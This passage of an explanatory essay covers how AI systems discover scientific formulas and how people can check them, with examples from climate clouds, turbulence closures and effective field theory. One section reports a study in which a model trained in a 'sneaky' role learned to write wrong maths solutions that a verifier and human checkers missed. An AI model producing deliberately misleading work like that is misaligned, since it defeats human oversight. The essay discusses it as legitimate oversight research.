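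In one altered world, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The new law is exactly as short as Newton's, so an agent cannot use parsimony to choose between them, but the difference is easy to measure. If one planet orbits its star in a year, a planet four times as far from the star would take 5.7 years under the new law, instead of the 8 years given by Kepler's third law.

Models in 2025 could find some altered laws, but their success rate fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and small amounts of noise also lowered it. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse. They stopped exploring early and accepted a formula that fitted well enough.

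Newer models do better. Huang and colleagues first tested which published formulas each model could reproduce from a list of the variables alone. All fourteen models could do so for 11 of the 118 problems, and none could for 46. In the simulated worlds, the models found the published form in 92 per cent of attempts on the familiar problems and 61 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. They found the complete altered law in 12 to 13 per cent of attempts on both, so memory evidently helped them only with the published part of the law.

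GPT-6 recovered the complete law on 42 per cent of all problems, and on 39 per cent of those that no model could recite. This is good evidence of real discovery, but GPT-6 still submitted an incomplete or wrong law more often than a right one, even though it could choose its own measurements. By comparison, the best systems now exceed 90 per cent on the rearranged textbook equations in LLM-SRBench.

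### A correct law without its mechanism

Even a correct formula can leave the reader with a false belief about what produces the relation it describes. Kepler had the right law for the planets but wrongly thought that a force from the Sun swept them round their orbits. His was an *observed law*, which relates quantities that people can measure. Newton supplied the *mechanism* behind it, meaning the parts and interactions that produce the relation.

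Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *MechBench* to test the two separately. According to 机器之心, the benchmark starts from 16 families of known mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and changes them so that no textbook contains the answer. Agents see only the outward measurements and some scientific background, and must submit both the law and the mechanism. The researchers then use the submitted mechanism to calculate an internal quantity that the law does not determine, and compare it with the true value. They also remove problems for which they find a rival mechanism that would produce the same observations.

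Of the 512 problems, 80 form a core set. The table gives the results on this set, with the equivalent numbers of problems.

| Model | Found the law | Found the mechanism | Found the law but not the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.0% (28) | 13.75% (11) | 18 of 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% (58) | 47.5% (38) | 25 of 58 |

GPT-6 Astra found far more correct laws and mechanisms than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it was less likely to get the mechanism wrong when it had found a correct law. It still did so more than 40 per cent of the time. On the hardest problems, with five changes to the original mechanism, it found half of the laws and only 12.5 per cent of the mechanisms.

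Part of the difficulty is finding the law. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law, its success with the mechanism rose from 13.75 to 45 per cent. It still failed on more than half of the problems, even though it had the correct formula and the ambiguous cases had already been removed.

*Unsatz* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that experiment on simulated worlds and submit programs. The researchers took 490 failed attempts and fitted the constants of the true program to the measurements the agent had collected. In 268 of them, the fitted program passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data but chose the wrong structure. Agents also tended to choose revisions that reduced the error on data they already had, instead of those that predicted new data. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents often focused too much on predictive accuracy. They predicted better than human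 scientists but produced far less scientific insight.

A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a simulated detector. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it broke down when conditions changed.

Scientists would still not do better to accept mechanisms in prose. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain data in words. A separate language model then read only the explanation and predicted whether a response would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. On the hard problems, the model predicted correctly 50.8 per cent of the time with the best agent's explanations, not far above the 39.9 per cent with explanations taken from the wrong problem.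 With a correct explanation in words, it reached 82.9 per cent, and adding the equations and numbers raised this to 97.5 per cent. The reader could evidently work out more about what would happen from a mechanism stated as equations, and so had more opportunities to catch a mistake.

### The dispute over Ockham's razor

Scientists often justify short formulas by Ockham's razor, the medieval maxim that one should not assume more things than necessary. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues argue that the maxim is not a universal guide. Highly complex models now predict protein shapes and improve climate forecasts. Contrary to the traditional view, a model with more adjustable numbers than data points can still predict reliably from noisy data.

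They also distinguish two kinds of simplicity that scientists often confuse. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or variables, or because it is constrained, meaning that it could fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. The 20-digit constant above is simple only in the first sense, because it is a single component but could have matched any four periods. The argument about luck supports only a preference for constrained models, whereas most complexity scores in symbolic regression count components.

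Whether simplicity improves predictions depends on whether the simplifying assumption is true. Dubova and colleagues contrast an untested drug with aspirin. It may be sensible to start by assuming that the untested drug has no effect. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be simpler too, but probably wrong, given what aspirin is known to do in the body.

Vinuesa and colleagues' defence of parsimony is mainly about explanation, and a network can predict a protein's shape without explaining how it folds. The success of protein prediction therefore does not refute it. The two groups disagree mainly about where a scientist should start when there is little evidence.

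The history of a subject is probably the best guide to whether a short formula that fits the data is true. In orbital mechanics, short laws have survived centuries of new observations, so there is some evidence for preferring another short law. Cell biologists have much less reason to expect one. Preferring short formulas still reduces their risk of fitting noise, but it also makes them more likely to discard real causes that the data are too weak to reveal. Bengio and colleagues' penalty on length has the same drawback, because the data cannot outweigh it when the noise is above the limit.

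### What a reader can believe

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes hypotheses that summarise observations from those that predict new ones, state the effects of an intervention or identify what produces the result. The same formula can be any of these, and readers can't tell which from its symbols. The table applies the distinction to Kepler's third law.

| What somebody might believe about P² = a³ | Evidence that would support it |
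|---|---|
| It summarises the orbits on record | The fit to those orbits |
| It predicts other planets at similar distances from the Sun | Accurate predictions for planets left out of the search |
| It holds much farther out | Observations there, or a derivation from an established theory |
| It would still hold if the Sun were heavier | Observations of stars with different masses, which show that it would not |
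| Gravity produces the relation | Correct predictions of other effects of gravity, where rival explanations fail |

A short formula that fits the data well supports the first belief. It supports the second only if the data were plentiful and precise enough and nobody used the withheld planets to choose the formula. For the others, the reader needs evidence from outside the search, however simple its result looks.

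Philosophers disagree about how sharply laws and mechanisms differ. Siegel and Craver argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that only some laws describing observed regularities also explain them. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats a law as a mechanism of exceptionally broad scope. On either view, an overseer can ask whether a claim still holds in a new setting that shares the supposed mechanism.

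In *Unsatz*, agents that held a correct program for one simulated world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world that lacked the shared mechanism, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The correct program therefore helped mainly when the new world shared its mechanism. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a formula that merely approximated the first world.

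## Can experts find the errors in a formula they can read?

Readers look for errors in a formula by comparing it with what they already know about the subject. Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that researchers who search for equations tend to overlook this because they treat short formulas as understandable.

Rowan and Doostan classified 16 papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression by what they meant by "interpretable". All 16 meant that a formula was short and made of familiar functions. Eight also meant that a reader could easily work out how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two meant that the reader knew the physical meaning of its terms.

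### Short formulas that nobody understands

Suppose an engineer pushes on the free end of a beam with force F and fits a formula for how far the end moves:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

Above a force of λ₁/(2λ₂), the formula predicts that the beam will bend less as the force increases. An engineer will recognise this as an error. They will interpret the second term as the beam stiffening as it bends, and will not use the formula for large forces.

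Rowan and Doostan then let F be the hours a student spends studying and u the student's test score relative to the average. The formula is as short as before, but the reader can no longer easily tell whether the downturn is an error, because tired students may really do worse.

Rowan and Doostan therefore define a learned model as interpretable, whatever its length, if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles or if it fills a known gap in a model they derived that way. One such gap is the relation between how far a material deforms and how much energy it stores. Engineers know what that relation is for, so Rowan and Doostan would call it interpretable even if a large neural network represented it.

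Under this definition, a truly new law is not interpretable when somebody finds it. Kepler's laws would have become interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them. Basic principles could never be interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from.

A reader can find errors without meeting this demanding standard for understanding. The engineer rejected the downturn in the beam formula without deriving the whole formula, because they knew that pushing harder does not straighten a beam.

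A reader can also test a term that nobody can explain. Rowan and Doostan imagine a search that returns an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a fluid. Three of its terms describe known processes: the fluid carries the substance along, the substance spreads out, and it reacts. The fourth, λ₄|∂c/∂x|c, matches no known process. Rejecting it for that reason would rule out discovery, but a reader can work out what it predicts. The term is zero wherever the concentration is uniform, and if an experimenter doubles the concentration everywhere, it quadruples while the other three terms double. An experiment could therefore show that the term is wrong even if nobody knows what it means.

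Rowan and Doostan see a use for short formulas that nobody can yet explain. A later theorist might derive a short equation from basic principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but would have little hope of deriving the nested functions of a neural network.

### Inspecting a formula for clouds

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often 50 to 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to show individual clouds. They therefore need a rule that estimates how much of each cell is cloudy. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, used PySR to find such a rule from simulations with a much finer grid of about 2.5 kilometres. With rounded constants, it is

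cloud cover = 0.44 + 1.16H − 0.0145D + 2.03H² + 0.00066D²H
+ 0.2(g + 3)g²
− 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06).

H is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, D is the temperature minus its average of 257 kelvin (−16 °C), and g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. The variables w and i are the amounts of cloud water and cloud ice, in milligrams per kilogram of air. The model replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, and sets cloud cover to zero if there is no cloud water or ice.

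The formula has five inputs and ten adjustable constants. It accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in cloud cover, compared with 96 per cent for a neural network with the same inputs. A network with 24 inputs had a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 5.5 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 10.2 for the formula.

Grundner and colleagues wrote down seven requirements for a sensible rule and used them to choose among about 600 candidate equations. Cloud cover should:

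1. stay between 0 and 100 per cent;
2. be zero without cloud water or ice;
3. not fall as humidity rises;
4. not fall as cloud water increases;
5. not fall as cloud ice increases;
6. not rise with temperature;
7. change smoothly.

The third check showed that the formula wrongly makes cloud cover rise again when the air gets very dry, because of the H² term. At the average temperature, with plenty of cloud water and no change in humidity with height, it gives 28 per cent cloud cover at a relative humidity of 32 per cent, but 48 per cent in completely dry air. Grundner and colleagues solved for the humidity at which the trend reverses and set the model to use that value whenever the air is drier. The correction affected about 1 per cent of the data and did not reduce accuracy. Their network had a similar error above 95 per cent humidity, but they judged that a comparable repair would be difficult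 there.

The sixth requirement still fails in some conditions. The D²H term grows with the square of the temperature difference, so in humid air it eventually outweighs the cooling-related term −0.0145D. At 90 per cent humidity, cloud cover starts to rise with temperature above about 21 °C, an ordinary temperature in the tropics. The effect is small at first. With plenty of cloud water, cover rises from 70 per cent at 21 °C to 72 per cent at 31 °C. A reader can find the threshold in the formula with a line of calculus, but would have to try many combinations of inputs to find it in a network.

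However, an expert's requirements can be wrong too. When Grundner and colleagues divided the simulation data into groups with similar conditions, cloud cover rose with humidity in every group but fell with rising temperature in only about 78 per cent of them. The requirements for water and ice held in similar shares of the groups. A formula that breaks one of these requirements may therefore be describing the data correctly, and the reader has to check whether the data break it under the same conditions.

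The term 0.2(g + 3)g² was harder to interpret. Grundner and colleagues removed it and found that the predictions got worse mostly over the sea, about a kilometre up, where warm air lay above cooler air. These are the conditions for marine stratocumulus, thin sheets of low cloud that climate models often miss. The term peaks where humidity falls by 2 per kilometre (20 percentage points per 100 metres), close to the drop they expected at the top of such clouds.

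This explanation is plausible, but Grundner and colleagues could drop the term without losing accuracy after they adjusted the other constants to a second dataset, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. The original simulations also represented shallow clouds poorly. A convincing explanation of a term is therefore not enough to show that the real atmosphere behaves that way.

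### The same formula inside a climate model

A formula that works on stored data may fail in a simulation, where its output affects the weather. Clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ground, which changes temperature and humidity, which in turn change the clouds. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) tested for this by putting the formula into ICON-A, the atmospheric part of a German climate model.

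At first the model had far too much cloud, and its radiation values were far from the observations. The researchers then adjusted 24 constants automatically, ten of them in the cloud formula, starting with two-day simulations and working up to year-long ones. They tuned the original model in the same way for comparison. In simulations of 1979 to 1999, the new formula reduced the error in cloud cover by 15.4 per cent worldwide and by 75.8 per cent over the Southern Ocean. Most other results, such as rainfall and temperature, were about as accurate as before. Over Canada and Greenland, where the original model already had too much cloud, the new one had even more.

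Tuning also changed what a reader would learn from the constants. The first constant is the cloud cover at average humidity and temperature when the other two parts of the formula contribute nothing, and tuning lowered it from 0.44 to 0.12. It had evidently compensated for other parts of the climate model, so a reader should not treat it as a measured property of clouds. Tuning also shifted the temperature problem, so that cloud cover at 90 per cent humidity starts to rise with temperature at about 41 °C instead of 21 °C.

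The researchers also warmed the sea surface by 4 °C in a simulation. Total cloud cover fell by 1.65 per cent and cloud tops rose, as climate scientists expect. The result is reassuring about how the formula behaves outside the conditions it was fitted to, but nobody has observations of such a climate to check it against.

### A turbulence formula that fitted well and failed

Simulations of turbulent fluids have the same problem with small eddies that climate models have with clouds. They need a *closure*, a formula for how eddies too small for the grid affect the larger flow. In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) used sparse regression to search for closures in detailed simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of convection in a fluid heated from below.

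For two-dimensional turbulence, the resulting formulas predicted the small eddies' effect with a correlation of about 0.99 with the true values. The search found the same terms in flows with very different conditions. The formulas also had the same form and constants as the nonlinear gradient model, a closure that physicists had derived in the 1970s. A reader who judged them by accuracy, consistency and agreement with theory would have accepted them.

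But every simulation that used them failed. Fine ripples appeared in the flow and grew until the simulation blew up, even on the finest grids tested.

In two dimensions, ordinary algebra reveals the likely reason. Let u and v be the flow speeds in the x and y directions, and write a = ∂u/∂x, b = ∂u/∂y and c = ∂v/∂x. Because the fluid cannot be compressed, ∂v/∂y = −a. The closure gives three stresses, which measure how the small eddies push on the larger flow:

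τₓₓ = k(a² + b²)
τₓᵧ = ka(c − b)
τᵧᵧ = k(a² + c²)

Here k depends only on the size of the eddies that the grid leaves out. The rate at which the large flow passes energy to the small eddies is

−[aτₓₓ + (b + c)τₓᵧ − aτᵧᵧ]
= −ka[(a² + b²) + (c² − b²) − (a² + c²)]
= 0.

The closure therefore transfers no energy between large and small eddies at any point in any flow. Real turbulence transfers energy in both directions. Without that exchange, the simulation probably had no proper way to remove energy from the smallest ripples it could represent.

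A reader could do this calculation in a few minutes, but only if they knew to check energy transfer. Specialists had already described the problem in the 2000s. The correlation of 0.99 did not reveal it, because a formula can reproduce the pattern of stresses almost exactly and still be wrong about how they line up with the stretching of the flow.

The convection simulations also blew up, although their closure did transfer kinetic energy fairly accurately. Jakhar and colleagues suspected instead that the closure poorly predicted how small eddies return potential energy to larger ones. An expert who checked only for the fault in two-dimensional turbulence would have passed the convection formula.

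The diagnosis led to a better formula. In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) repeated the search for two-dimensional turbulence with 930 possible terms, this time scoring each candidate on energy transfer as well as on the stresses. They found the old closure plus one group of terms made of products of second derivatives of the flow speeds. These terms are the next step in the series from which the original closure was derived. Physicists could have worked them out decades earlier, but had mostly turned to other closures that kept simulations stable.

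The new closure captures about 62 per cent of the average energy transfer, compared with none before. Simulations with it stay stable if the grid is fine enough to capture more than 80 per cent of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is spinning. They also reproduce the frequency of extreme eddies, unlike simulations with the standard closures tested alongside it.

Being able to read the first formula did not prevent the failure, but it let the researchers identify a specific cause and then change what the search rewarded.

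### Experiments on people

Experts who knew the subject well made these inspections, and they had weeks or months to study a single formula. So the inspections do not show how often an ordinary reader would catch a mistake. The best-known experiments on that question used house prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public and registered their hypotheses in advance.

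In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a simple model. The model added up a price from either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. That made four groups, and a fifth had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person priced twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Every version of the model gave the same predictions, so any difference between the four groups that had one came from how the researchers presented it.

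People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow the model's advice when it was good. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions than people who did not see one. The later experiments explored why.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on catching the large mistakes |
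|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | People who saw the formula did worse |
| 2 | Lowered prices to typical US levels | The same result |
| 3 | Asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model | People who saw the formula did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Warned some people that an apartment was unusual | The difference almost disappeared among those who got the warning |

The numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment is stronger evidence for this than the third, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, whereas the third compares people across separate experiments.

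Scientists might do better than the public, since they are used to equations and would know more about the subject. They also check whether a formula is right in general, whereas these participants judged one prediction at a time. But experts can misread programs too. Kasenberg and colleagues, who searched for programs that describe how people learn, at first misread a rule in one of their own.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) built a readability score from a survey that tested whether people could work out a formula's result and say how it would change with one of the inputs. Placing one function directly inside another, such as a logarithm inside a sine, lowered the score by about as much as five extra additions. PySR's standard score, by contrast, counts a sine and a plus sign as one part each. The survey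 tested only whether people could use a formula, which can be just as easy when the formula is false.

In a 2022 symbolic regression competition, entrants produced formulas to forecast COVID-19 in New York State, and an expert rated how trustworthy each one seemed. This test is closer to how scientists would use such formulas, but it measures only one person's trust. Since nobody knew the true formula, the ratings cannot show whether that trust was justified.

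None of these studies ran a more direct test, in which scientists would review formulas from their own field, some with planted errors, and researchers would count the errors the scientists found and the correct formulas they rejected.

### Training AI to write answers that people can check

Developers can also try to make a model's output easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the written solutions became harder for people to check.

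They then added a second, smaller model that judged whether each solution was right. The main model earned a reward in its "helpful" role for writing correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, and in its "sneaky" role for writing wrong solutions that convinced it. The smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the main model had not been trained on their judgements. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately.

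The model trained to write clearer solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The models in this experiment are now old, and the gap may be different for current ones. The method also needs problems with known answers for training, such as school problems, so it can't be trained directly on open scientific questions. The sneaky solutions show that a model can learn to write errors that people miss, which is a risk for any oversight that relies on readers.

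### What to check

The experiments with apartment prices suggest that readers should decide what they expect before they look at the formula. For the cloud formula, they would write down that dry air should have less cloud. For a turbulence closure, they would write down that energy should pass between large and small eddies. Readers can do the first four of the six checks in the table with pencil and paper or with software, but the last two need data or a simulation.

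| Check | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Work out the units of every constant and make sure that all the terms can be added | The constant in the cloud formula's D²H term is in units of 1/K², so a copy that left out the square on D would fail |
| Limits | Set each input to zero, then make it very large | With no cloud water or ice, the last term of the cloud formula subtracts 0.94, which removes nearly all cloud |
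| Signs | Find where raising an input changes the result in the wrong direction, and whether the data do the same | The uncorrected cloud formula gives more cloud in completely dry air than at 32 per cent humidity |
| Symmetries | Change something that should make no difference | Adding the same constant speed to a whole flow should not alter the stresses from small eddies. The closures pass because they contain only differences in speed, but a term in u² would fail |
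| Range | Compare the inputs used to find the formula with those it will meet in use | Cloud ice in ERA5 reached twice the highest value in the original data. Before retuning, none of the cloud rules tested there, including the networks, explained even 15 per cent of the variation |
| Stability | Run the formula inside the simulation that will use it, and track quantities such as energy | The first turbulence closures had a correlation of up to 0.99 with the true stresses, and every simulation with them blew up |

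## Why does preferring few terms fail in field theories?

A field is a quantity with a value at every point of space and time, such as temperature or magnetic field strength. A *field theory* is a theory whose basic quantities are fields. Physicists use such theories to describe fluids, light and every known particle. In a quantum field theory, an electron is a small ripple in a field that extends through all of space.

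Physicists usually write a field theory as a *Lagrangian*, a single expression from which they derive all of the theory's equations of motion. For a weight on a spring, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the energy stored in the spring, ½Mv² − ½kx². To find the motion, they add up this quantity over time and look for the path where a slight change barely affects the total. That path obeys Newton's law for a spring, M × acceleration = −kx. For a field, the sum covers space as well as time.

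A simple Lagrangian for a field φ, with one number at each point, has three terms:

L = ½(∂φ)² − ½m²φ² − (λ/24)φ⁴

Here (∂φ)² measures how quickly the field varies over time and space, m is the mass of the field's particles, and λ sets how strongly those particles scatter off one another.

A symmetry is a change that leaves the Lagrangian the same. Replacing φ with −φ leaves all three terms unchanged but reverses the sign of φ³, so a theory with this symmetry cannot contain a φ³ term. *Gauge symmetry* is stricter. Physicists often describe electricity and magnetism with four potentials, quantities whose slopes give the electric and magnetic fields. Adding the slopes of any smooth function to the potentials leaves those fields unchanged, so the Lagrangian must not change either. This rules out a term with the square of the potentials, which would give particles of light a mass.

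Physicists use symmetry to decide which terms a theory may contain. SINDy and PySR instead search for short expressions that fit the data, and in field theories this often conflicts with choosing terms by symmetry.

### Too many terms to choose from

Suppose a scientist records the pressure and the three components of the velocity throughout a fluid and wants to run SINDy. Each of these four quantities has three first derivatives in space and six second derivatives, which makes 40 variables including the original four. A library of all products of up to two variables has 861 terms, and one with products of up to three has 12,341.

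A reviewer who needs a minute to read the 56 terms of the Lorenz library would need more than three and a half hours to read 12,341 terms, and would probably not notice if one were missing.

A short result is also more likely to fit by luck when the library is this large, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose five terms from 12,341. A library with thousands of terms is likely to contain many that thresholded regression cannot reliably distinguish using the recorded data.

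### Small terms that belong in the theory

An *effective field theory* is a field theory that includes every term its symmetries allow, ranked by how much each matters at a given scale. Anisha, Biekötter and König (2026), in *Effective Quantum Field Theory and SMEFT*, explain the idea with two separated electric charges. An observer close to the charges can tell that there are two, but from far away their combined field looks almost like that of a single charge.

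If the charges are equal, the potential at a distance r from their midpoint, along the line through both, is that of one combined charge multiplied by

1 + (d/2r)² + (d/2r)⁴ + …

At a distance of 10d, the second term adds 0.25 per cent. A search that dropped every contribution below 1 per cent would delete this term and return a shorter but still very accurate formula. But the term is the clearest evidence that there are two charges, and its size gives the distance between them. Manohar (2018) points out in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* that a distant observer with accurate enough instruments can work out the size of a group of charges from such corrections.

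In particle physics, the ratio that matters is usually E/Λ, where E is the energy of a collision and Λ is the energy at which unknown heavier particles would appear. *Power counting* means ranking terms by the power of this ratio in their contributions. The dimension of a term built from φ is the number of φs plus the number of derivatives, so φ⁴ and (∂φ)² have dimension 4 and φ⁶ has dimension 6. A term of dimension D contributes about (E/Λ)^(D−4) times as much as a term of dimension 4.

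The Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, has no terms above dimension 4. Its extension, the Standard Model effective field theory (SMEFT), adds higher-dimension terms to describe how undiscovered heavy particles would affect the known ones. *2, 84, 30, 993, 560, 15456, 11962, 261485,* (Henning, Lu and colleagues, 2015) counts these terms. Matter particles come in three generations, which differ mainly in mass, and the numbers in the title are the counts for a theory with only one generation. The last two columns of the table apply the power-counting rule to a single term.

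| Dimension | Terms with one generation | Terms with three generations | Relative size at E = 0.1Λ | Relative size at E = 0.9Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 84 | 3,045 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 30 | 1,542 | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 993 | 44,807 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 15,456 | 2,092,441 | 0.000001 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 5,474,170 | 7,557,369,962 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.31 |

Even specialists have trouble listing the terms. Henning and colleagues found that an earlier analysis had missed 62 of the 993 terms at dimension 8. *Enumerating the operators of an effective field theory* (2019) describes a different method that can verify the counts up to dimension 15. If an AI system submitted a SMEFT Lagrangian, a reviewer would need such software to check whether it was complete.

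A scientist who sets a threshold in SINDy assumes that most coefficients are zero. In an effective field theory, only a symmetry gives physicists a reason to expect a coefficient to be exactly zero. They expect the other coefficients to be nonzero, with sizes that roughly follow the power-counting rule.

Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force shows how deleting a small term could remove a whole process from a theory. Physicists now understand its main term as the low-energy effect of the W boson, a heavy particle unknown at the time. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the term's relative size is about 10⁻⁷, so almost any threshold would delete it. But nothing else in the theory allows a muon to decay, so without this term muons would last forever instead of about two millionths of a second.

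How much a term matters also depends on the measurement. Manohar notes that the weak force shifts the energy levels of hydrogen so little that physicists can ignore it unless they need an accuracy of about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, compared with the 13.6 electronvolts that bind the atom. Yet it is the main reason atoms behave slightly differently from their mirror images. A search using only the energy levels would discard the term most needed to explain that difference.

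Power counting still keeps a theory manageable, and Shalyt and colleagues call it a "strict simplicity criterion". Physicists choose the accuracy they need and drop every term above the corresponding dimension, whatever its coefficient. They can then estimate the error from the first terms they left out. Removing individual terms because their fitted coefficients fall below a threshold gives no such estimate. Manohar contrasts effective theories with a simple quark model that predicts the properties of particles such as the proton to within about 25 per cent, but has no next term that would improve its predictions.

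Physicists often fit only some of the SMEFT terms, because fitting thousands at once is not feasible. According to Anisha and colleagues, they typically choose the terms with particular theories of new particles in mind. This is reasonable, but the results then apply only to theories of that kind.

### The same theory in three terms or five

The number of terms in a Lagrangian also depends on how somebody chooses to write the field. In the three-term Lagrangian above, replace φ everywhere with φ + cφ³/Λ², where c is any number. To first order in 1/Λ², the result has five terms:

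L = ½(∂φ)² − ½m²φ² − (λ/24 + cm²/Λ²)φ⁴ + (3c/Λ²)φ²(∂φ)² − (λc/6Λ²)φ⁶

Experimenters measure how particles scatter, not φ itself, and to this order both Lagrangians give the same predictions. For a collision between two particles, the simplest calculation with the original Lagrangian gives an amplitude of −λ, whose square determines how likely the particles are to scatter. In the five-term version, the addition to the φ⁴ term contributes −24cm²/Λ² and the φ²(∂φ)² term contributes +24cm²/Λ². These cancel, so the amplitude is again −λ.

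*Covariance of Scattering Amplitudes from Counting Carefully* (2025) compares such a substitution to changing the variable in an integral, which does not alter the integral's value. The predictions match exactly only if physicists keep every term that the substitution produces. *Assessing (H)EFT theory errors by pitting EoM against Field Redefinitions* (2025) works through an example in which a first-order shortcut guarantees the same predictions only to first order.

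A complexity score that counts terms would be higher for the five-term version, although both versions describe the same physics. Removing φ²(∂φ)² because its coefficient was small would do more harm, since the contributions would no longer cancel and a correct theory would give wrong predictions. Refitting the remaining coefficients could correct the predictions, but data from collisions in which two particles produce only two would not be enough. In the simplest calculations, the φ⁶ term has an effect only when at least six particles take part, counting both incoming and outgoing ones.

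Some terms can even cancel each other completely. Anisha and colleagues consider the pair

C₁φ³∂²φ + C₂φ²(∂φ)²,

where ∂²φ is a combination of second derivatives. Adding either term to a Lagrangian changes its predictions, but only the combination C₁ − C₂/3 matters. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 3, the pair has no effect. The reason is that φ³∂²φ + 3φ²(∂φ)² is itself a derivative, and the sum of a derivative over all of space and time depends only on what happens at the far edges, where the fields vanish. No experiment can therefore determine C₁ and C₂ separately.

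Physicists remove such duplicates by agreeing on which terms to keep, and the counts in the table above exclude duplicates. But the choice is a convention. *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements* (2010), for example, uses a substitution like the one above to convert a term with derivatives into a φ⁶ term. Two AI systems could therefore submit Lagrangians that share few terms but give the same prediction for every measurement. To check whether the two are equivalent, a reviewer would have to convert one into the other or compare their predictions.

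A change of notation can also make a result much shorter. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds quarks together in protons. The usual method for calculating how two gluons turn into four requires 220 diagrams, each representing a long expression. In the 1980s, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that some of the amplitudes fit on one line when written in suitable variables. *An introduction to gauge theories and group theory in particle physics* (2026) attributes the length of the diagram calculations to the redundancy in gauge theories, in which many different potentials describe the same physical situation. A search that penalised length in the usual notation would probably reject a law that is very short in another.

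### Constants that change with energy

In a quantum field theory, the values of a formula's constants depend on the energy at which they are measured, although readers usually assume they are fixed. For example, the strength of the electric force is about 1/137.036 for charges that are far apart, but rises to about 1/128 in collisions with enough energy to make a Z boson.

The strong force changes much more, and in the opposite direction. Its strength, α_s, is about 0.22 at an energy corresponding to the mass of a bottom quark. At higher energies it roughly follows

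1/α_s(E) = 1/α_s(E₀) + 1.22 × ln(E/E₀),

which gives about 0.12 at the mass of the W boson, almost 20 times as high. If α_s were a coefficient in SINDy, a threshold of 0.2 would keep its term in the first case and delete it in the second. With data from the whole range, a search for fixed coefficients might add a false term to make up for the change.

A coefficient that is zero at one energy can also be non-zero at another. Anisha and colleagues work through the decay of a bottom quark through a W boson. The symmetries allow two terms linking the four quarks involved. At the mass of the W boson, the simplest calculation gives only one of them a non-zero coefficient. The strong force then mixes the two terms. At the mass of the bottom quark, the equations Anisha and colleagues derive give the missing term a coefficient about a quarter the size of the other.

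Manohar concludes that a coefficient of zero is special only if a symmetry requires it. An undiscovered heavy particle might produce only a few SMEFT terms at the energy scale of its mass. But experimenters at lower energies would see more terms, and a search for the shortest Lagrangian that fits their data could give a misleading picture of the particle.

An overseer therefore needs to know the scale at which each coefficient applies. This is also true outside particle physics. In the turbulence closures of Jakhar and colleagues, the correct value of the factor k depends on the grid.

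### One line that nobody can solve by hand

Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, has a Lagrangian that fits on one line:

L = −¼G² + Σ q̄(iγD − m)q

G describes the gluon fields, q describes each type of quark, m is that quark's mass, the γ are fixed matrices, and D is a derivative that includes the gluons' effect on the quark. A trained reader can check that every part has the right symmetry and units.

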